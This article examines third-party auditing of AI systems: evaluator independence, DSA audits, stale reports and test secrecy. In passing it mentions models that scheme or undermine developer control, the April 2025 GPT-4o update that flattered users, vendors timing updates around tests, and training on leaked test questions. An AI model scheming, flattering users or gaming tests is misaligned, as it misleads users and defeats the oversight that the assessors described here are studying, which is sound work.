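Unlike limited and reasonable assurance, AVERI's levels depend largely on how badly a dishonest company could mislead the assessor. An accountant who samples 25 model changes usually starts from a list that the company's systems produced. At AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to detect a second set of servers that wasn't on any list.

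OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce looks like AAL-1 on this scale. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is probably nearer AAL-2, at least on paper, because it covers practices and incidents as well as models. Neither is close to AAL-3 as long as the company decides what the assessor sees.

A high assurance level doesn't mean a good result, because a developer could undergo the most thorough audit and still receive a very bad report.

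### Who pays, who chooses and who else is a client

A provider that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays the assessor, proposes the scope, and decides who receives the report. If the provider finds the assessor too strict, it can hire a different one the next year.

The new arrangements remove the fee. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration report, although it did get free use of Anthropic's models, and it relies on donations. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. This is an improvement, but an evaluator that takes no money still depends on the company for future access. The company knows that losing this access could hurt a nonprofit whose reputation depends on seeing inside the leading laboratories.

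The companies also still choose who assesses them and how much access to give. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company with secrets would want this, but a company could also use confidentiality as a pretext for excluding a well-known critic. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's best protection is that it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

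Advice creates a different conflict, as when AIUC tests safeguards it has advised on. Apollo's conflict is milder. It previously worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An accounting firm whose client had recently tried to buy it would face questions about its independence.

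Personal ties can also create conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to withdraw under an accountant's standard of independence, which would generally treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict. The field is small, so most people who know how to test a frontier model know someone who builds one, and a rule that excluded all of them might leave only assessors who can't do the work.

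Accountants haven't settled their own independence rules either. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the AICPA is considering how private equity and technology affect auditors' independence.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence that it matters who pays an auditor is unusually good, though it comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

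They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system for two years. The other 240 kept the old one. For the 233 plants:

- the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- independent engineers returned to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements;
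- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system the auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is the most useful finding for AI assurance because it shows that the terms of the job changed what auditors reported, even though they already knew how to measure pollution.

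However, the researchers introduced the random assignment, pooled fee, repeat measurements and bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the effect. A reform that copied only the pooled fee might achieve much less.

The Gujarat evidence applies best to ordinary SOC 2 work. Many firms can check whether a chatbot provider closes former employees' accounts, and a second assessor can repeat the check from the same logs. Delve's accusers describe a system much like Gujarat's old one, in which customers choose a cheap supplier and every report comes out clean.

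The Gujarat scheme carries over less well to frontier models. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and expect roughly the same reading, but an evaluator who repeats METR's interviews won't get the same answers, and the model may have changed. Random assignment also wouldn't add much independence with six developers and perhaps a handful of evaluators able to do the work, particularly as METR already works with two of the six. And the Gujarat regulator could punish a plant with a bad reading, which gave the plants a reason to care what the auditors found.

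### What the White House Accord leaves out

The Accord doesn't state who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another assessment firm, makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and wants rules for auditors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) had already reported in September that the Accord names no auditors.

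Schellman and A-LIGN both stand to gain from stricter rules. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review, and established assessment firms already have procedures for much of this. Sullivan argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut as well as protect the public, which at least makes the commercial interest clear.

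But the gap is visible to anyone who reads the Accord, and Desai's warning has already partly come true. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's employee-like access, and OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz, presents its pilots as meeting the same commitments. An ongoing arrangement that covers the company's practices and a six-week one that covers a selection of tests may both count as meeting them.

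The vagueness does have some merit. A rule written by assurance firms in September might have required a licence or accreditation that METR and Apollo don't have. Developers would then have hired firms that had the right credentials but knew little about how to tell whether a model is deceiving them. Desai accepts that neither technical skill nor assurance experience is enough alone. A sensible rule would let a team qualify on its members' combined skills, as the standard for certifiers of AI management systems does.

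### Ways to make assessors more trustworthy

Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, is the only remedy that can easily include a legal right to enter a company's premises, which bank examiners have but METR does not. But licensing needs officials who can tell a good evaluation method from a bad one, and such officials are about as scarce as evaluators.

Accreditation is less drastic, and it works for ISO/IEC 42001 because the accreditor has a standard to apply. No accepted standard exists for judging whether a model would undermine its developer's control, so METR currently has nothing to be accredited against. A more modest option is to document the conditions an assessor worked under, as Transluce will do using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can then compare terms without anyone having to agree on methods.

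Peer review could help with METR's redacted report. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, read METR's files and publish one paragraph on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Competitors would still not see the evidence, and members of Parliament would not have to rely on METR's word alone. But evaluators in a small field may go easy on each other, since this year's reviewer could be reviewed next year.

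With pooled fees, providers no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly. Suppose 200 chatbot providers each pay $15,000 into a common fund, which assigns the assessors and pays them $13,000 per examination. That leaves $400,000. If a repeat examination costs $10,000, the fund can repeat 40 of the 200 examinations, or one in five. An assessor who signs ten careless reports then has about an 89% chance that a second assessor will check at least one of them. But a provider that likes its cheap and friendly assessor won't volunteer, so a pool probably needs a law or a very large customer to make providers join.

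Britain is trying to build the profession first. In its roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and suggests that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to its growth are removed. The department planned for a group of interested organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on what information companies should share with them. This work would prepare the way for certifying or registering individual assessors. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

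Starting with individual assessors makes sense while the methods keep changing, because a person can learn a new test faster than a committee can revise a standard. A code of ethics could also require assessors to disclose the advice they have sold. But the government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026. A voluntary code would also bind only the assessors who sign it, and wouldn't require an AI provider to give any of them access.

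## Comparing reports and keeping them current

Suppose the furniture shop is choosing between two support agents, and each vendor sends it a clean report from a competent, independent assessor. The shop can treat the two reports as equal only if the assessors examined the same claim, covered the same parts of the system, and used the same test and threshold. The reports also have to be detailed enough for the shop to check this.

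### Two reports with the same opinion

These two invented reports are very different, but both end with the same sentence: "In our opinion, the controls over refunds worked effectively, in all material respects, from January to June."

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent pays no refund without a matching order | The agent follows the vendor's refund policy |
| Boundary | The agent, its instructions, the model and the payment tool | The vendor's own software, without the model |
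| Test | 3,000 simulated conversations, some by people trying to cheat | Questions to a manager and a sample of 25 paid refunds |
| Threshold | At most two false refunds | "No significant pattern of errors" |
| Form of report | Lists the version, each failure and what the vendor changed | "No exceptions noted" |

If one in 50 of agent B's refunds was false, a sample of 25 would still have a 60% chance of containing no false ones. If agent A had paid a false refund in one in 50 test conversations, its assessor would have seen about 60 false refunds.

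The better agent can even get the worse report. If agent A had paid three false refunds in 3,000 attempts, its assessor would have qualified the opinion, and a shop that reads only the opinions would have bought agent B. Vendor A might then ask for an easier test next year.

Some of this variety is deliberate. In the Journal of Accountancy, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware uses the term "scope negotiation" for deciding which risks an examination should address, and therefore which criteria apply. Richard Jackson of EY points out that an AI system for booking holidays needs less precision than one for heart surgery. A report tailored to one use is more helpful to customers with that use, but harder to compare with other reports.

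### How the audits of large online platforms began

In its Digital Services Act, the EU required yearly audit reports before anyone had settled the benchmarks. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they meet the Act's duties, such as dealing promptly with reports of illegal content and reducing wider risks to children or public debate. The audit reports on the first 19 companies' services came out in late 2024.

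*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditors to reach reasonable assurance, use a common report template and give a conclusion on each duty: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They must justify their samples, which have to reflect changes to the service. Each audited period must start when the last one ended.

But the rules don't specify what counts as complying with each duty. The auditor has to define the criteria based on the benchmarks the company itself uses. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that, for Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added "Management's definition" where one existed. EY and Meta had agreed in advance that EY wouldn't give opinions on legal interpretation.

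For example, the law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely way, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. A rival that promised 24 hours and sometimes took 30 could get a worse conclusion than Facebook while answering its users faster.

### Different conclusions about the same duty

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) compares all 19 first-round reports, some of which KPMG wrote. One duty concerned outside bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, but the Commission hadn't yet published its list of these bodies, so auditors had nothing to test. Zalando's auditor declined to give an opinion. Other auditors left the duty out of scope or gave a positive conclusion on the grounds that the platform had prepared as far as it could. A reader who counted positive conclusions would have ranked Zalando below platforms that received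 one for this duty, even though no auditor could test it.

Seventeen of the reports followed ISAE 3000. KPMG couldn't tell which standard the other two, on Wikipedia and X, followed. Sharing a standard didn't make the auditors' methods consistent. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how auditors tested the same rules on algorithms at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found significant inconsistencies in method and technical depth. The reports also covered different periods, and Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, concludes that this alone made comparisons between platforms "virtually impossible".

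The auditors disagreed most about duties that the Commission was already investigating. The large accounting firms generally withheld a conclusion, arguing that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook for this reason. FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave its conclusions anyway and found that X had failed in some of its duties to assess and reduce risks.

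Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, recounts that X then refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to the industry group that recommends withholding conclusions during an investigation, and it withheld its conclusions on these duties. X's audit reports therefore went from negative conclusions on these duties to none, without any auditor finding that X had fixed the problems.

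### What later rounds changed

Reported results improved in the second round of audits. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Most auditors also added a table of their conclusions, which makes a report of several hundred pages much easier to use.

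Some of the improvement may come from how KPMG counted. The percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the average improves when a new auditor reaches no conclusion on a duty that previously had a negative one. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform, but its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every paragraph of that article. One negative conclusion on an article with six paragraphs would count six times.

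The overall opinions are even less useful for comparison. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 20. In the second round, 83% of the overall opinions were negative. Auditors still disagreed about how to treat investigations. X's auditor gave them as a reason for a negative overall opinion, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave them as a reason for not issuing one.

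Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, had told the Commission that it expected companies and auditors to share an understanding of the criteria by the second round. They did not, but by the third round they largely agreed on the criteria for protecting children online. The Commission published guidelines on the subject in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their measures with them. Pornhub still refuses to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

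The common template made the reports look alike from the start, but only guidance on a particular subject gave readers something to compare. But Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rigid rules that don't suit different platforms or keep up with their algorithms.

An AI provider will soon have to go through the same process. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for meeting the extra duties. Under the audit rules, the first audited period starts around then and the auditor has a year to finish, so the first report on ChatGPT should be ready by about the end of 2027. It will cover OpenAI's duties under the Act, which is different from measuring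 how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong.

### A report on last year's agent

A comparable report can still be out of date. Suppose a Type 2 report on the support agent covers January to June and comes out in August. A customer who reads it the following July, just before the next one appears, is relying on evidence at least a year old. If the vendor updates the agent every two weeks, the agent has changed about 26 times since the period covered by the report.

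Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow unless somebody deliberately changes it. That assumption is still fair for a rule that closes former employees' accounts, but poor for an agent whose model, instructions and tools all change, sometimes at different companies.

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how fast this can happen. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

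OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and went ahead. An assessor who examined the release process could have found the test results and approval in order, because the control worked as designed even though its design omitted flattery.

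### Five ways to keep up

The assessor should record the exact model version, the date of the instructions and the list of tools, so that a customer can see whether the report still applies. A report that named only "GPT-4o" would have covered at least three different combinations of model and instructions within a few days. Recording these details is the cheapest response, and it costs almost nothing if the vendor keeps good records. This approach becomes expensive if customers insist on staying with the tested version, because someone then has to keep the old model running and fix its security holes. It also shows only that a report has expired and provides no newer evidence.

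A "bridge letter" covers the gap between the end of a report's period and the start of a customer's reliance on it. In it, the vendor's management states that nothing important has changed, or lists what has. A manager can write one in an hour, but the assessor usually doesn't sign it or test anything, so the customer has only the vendor's word, which the report was supposed to replace. A statement of "no material changes" would also be hard to believe for an agent with 26 updates.

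Retesting after defined changes gives the customer actual evidence, but it is hard to choose which changes should require a retest. Retesting after every edit quickly becomes expensive. Suppose one test conversation costs $2 to run and check. A test of 2,995 conversations, enough to support the claim of fewer than 0.1% false refunds, costs about $6,000, or $156,000 a year for 26 updates. A test of 300 conversations costs only $600 but can only support a claim of "below 1%". The vendor could run the long test for a new model and the short one for a change of wording. With four new models and 22 smaller changes, it would pay about $37,000 a year.

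Somebody must then decide which changes are small, and the vendor has a reason to count as many as possible. Under a similar rule in the Digital Services Act, a platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Albert found at least three first-round audits that recommended clearer policies on when this rule applies. None of the three suggested that a particular feature should have triggered an assessment, since the auditor would have had to decide what "critical" means. For the refund agent, it would help to have a written list of changes that don't count as small: any new model, any new payment tool, any higher refund limit and any change to the instructions about refunds.

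Testing on a fixed schedule, as AIUC-1 does each quarter, avoids arguments about what should trigger a test. Four long tests a year would cost $24,000. But an update released the day after a test can run for three months before the next one. A fault that lasts four days, like the one in GPT-4o, has about a 4% chance of overlapping with a one-day quarterly test. A vendor that knows the test date can also postpone a risky update until the test is over.

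Of these methods, only continuous monitoring checks the agent every day. Software can compare each refund with the order records and raise an alarm within minutes. The assessor can then test the monitor like any other control. Flattery and bad advice are harder to monitor, because the software has to rely on a fallible grader and read customers' conversations, which some contracts forbid. Monitoring also finds a mistake only after the agent has made it with a real customer, and only if somebody thought to look for that kind of mistake. OpenAI was monitoring early usage of the GPT-4o update and still took about two days to decide that something was wrong.

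A vendor could sensibly name the version, retest after the listed changes and monitor refunds in between. The yearly report would then cover how well this arrangement worked, and that information goes out of date more slowly than a test score. A shop that wants to know how the current agent performs would still have to ask for the latest test result.

### Public tests and secret tests

If every vendor has to pass the same test, vendors and their customers will want to see it. But once the questions are public, a vendor can train its agent on them, or a developer can do so by accident when collecting text from the web. The agent may then recognise the test's 500 ways of asking for a false refund but be fooled by a new one, much as web agents' defences failed against new attack pages.

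A secret test prevents this but requires more trust from readers. If its answer key is wrong about the returns policy, for example, every agent that gives the right answer loses marks. Nobody outside can spot the mistake, and a vendor that fails can't dispute a question it has never seen.

Test questions also become less secret as they are used. To test a model that runs on the developer's servers, the assessor has to send the questions there, and the developer may keep them. A contract can forbid the developer from training on them, but the assessor then relies on the same kind of promise that is hard to verify for customer data.

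A large pool of questions limits how much of it a developer can collect from past tests. Suppose a testing body writes 10,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each quarterly test. After a year, a developer that kept every question would have seen about 19% of the pool, and it would take three and a half years to see half. The testing body could publish its method, a hundred sample questions and every question it retires, and let a second assessor read the rest. Readers would still have to trust the two assessors, but they could judge the quality of the samples themselves. Writing 10,000 good questions is expensive, though, and a small testing firm would probably reuse old ones.

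A test becomes outdated even if nobody leaks it. Fraudsters invent new tricks, and once every agent scores 99%, the test no longer helps a shop choose between them. But if the questions are replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with those in earlier reports. If an agent resists 96% of attacks in the 2026 test and 91% in the 2027 test, the agent may have become worse, or the attacks may have become harder. The testing body can find out which by running both tests on the same version of the agent, which means paying for two tests in the year of the change.

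### Where common standards stand

Robert Seamans of New York University told the Journal of Accountancy that whatever definitions Europe develops have a good chance of becoming the de facto standard. The main European work is at CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies that are writing standards to support the AI Act. The Commission originally wanted these by April 2025. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covers quality management, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test of an agent. Other planned standards cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These will be more useful for comparing systems, but only if they specify how to measure those qualities rather than leaving the choice of measure to the provider.

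ISO and its partner body, the IEC, have made more progress on methods. Their 2022 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers how to measure and report the performance of models that sort things into categories. It would suit a filter that labels refund requests as honest or suspicious, but it is less useful for a chatbot that writes its own answers. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers the testing of AI systems more broadly, and the plans for it include red-teaming and systems that generate text.

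In January 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. They cover choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. If two assessors followed them, the shop could more easily see why their scores differed. The practices are voluntary and don't set a pass mark, and the proposed SOC 2 criteria wouldn't set one either.

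This is partly because a standards body can't know how many false refunds a furniture shop can afford. Supkis Cheek expects that, without American standards, many narrow criteria for particular industries or technologies will become best practice. A vendor that serves shops, banks and hospitals might then have to pass three different tests. For refunds, though, narrow criteria might be the quicker route. Ten retailers could agree on one claim, one test and one threshold, and ask every vendor for a result on its current version.
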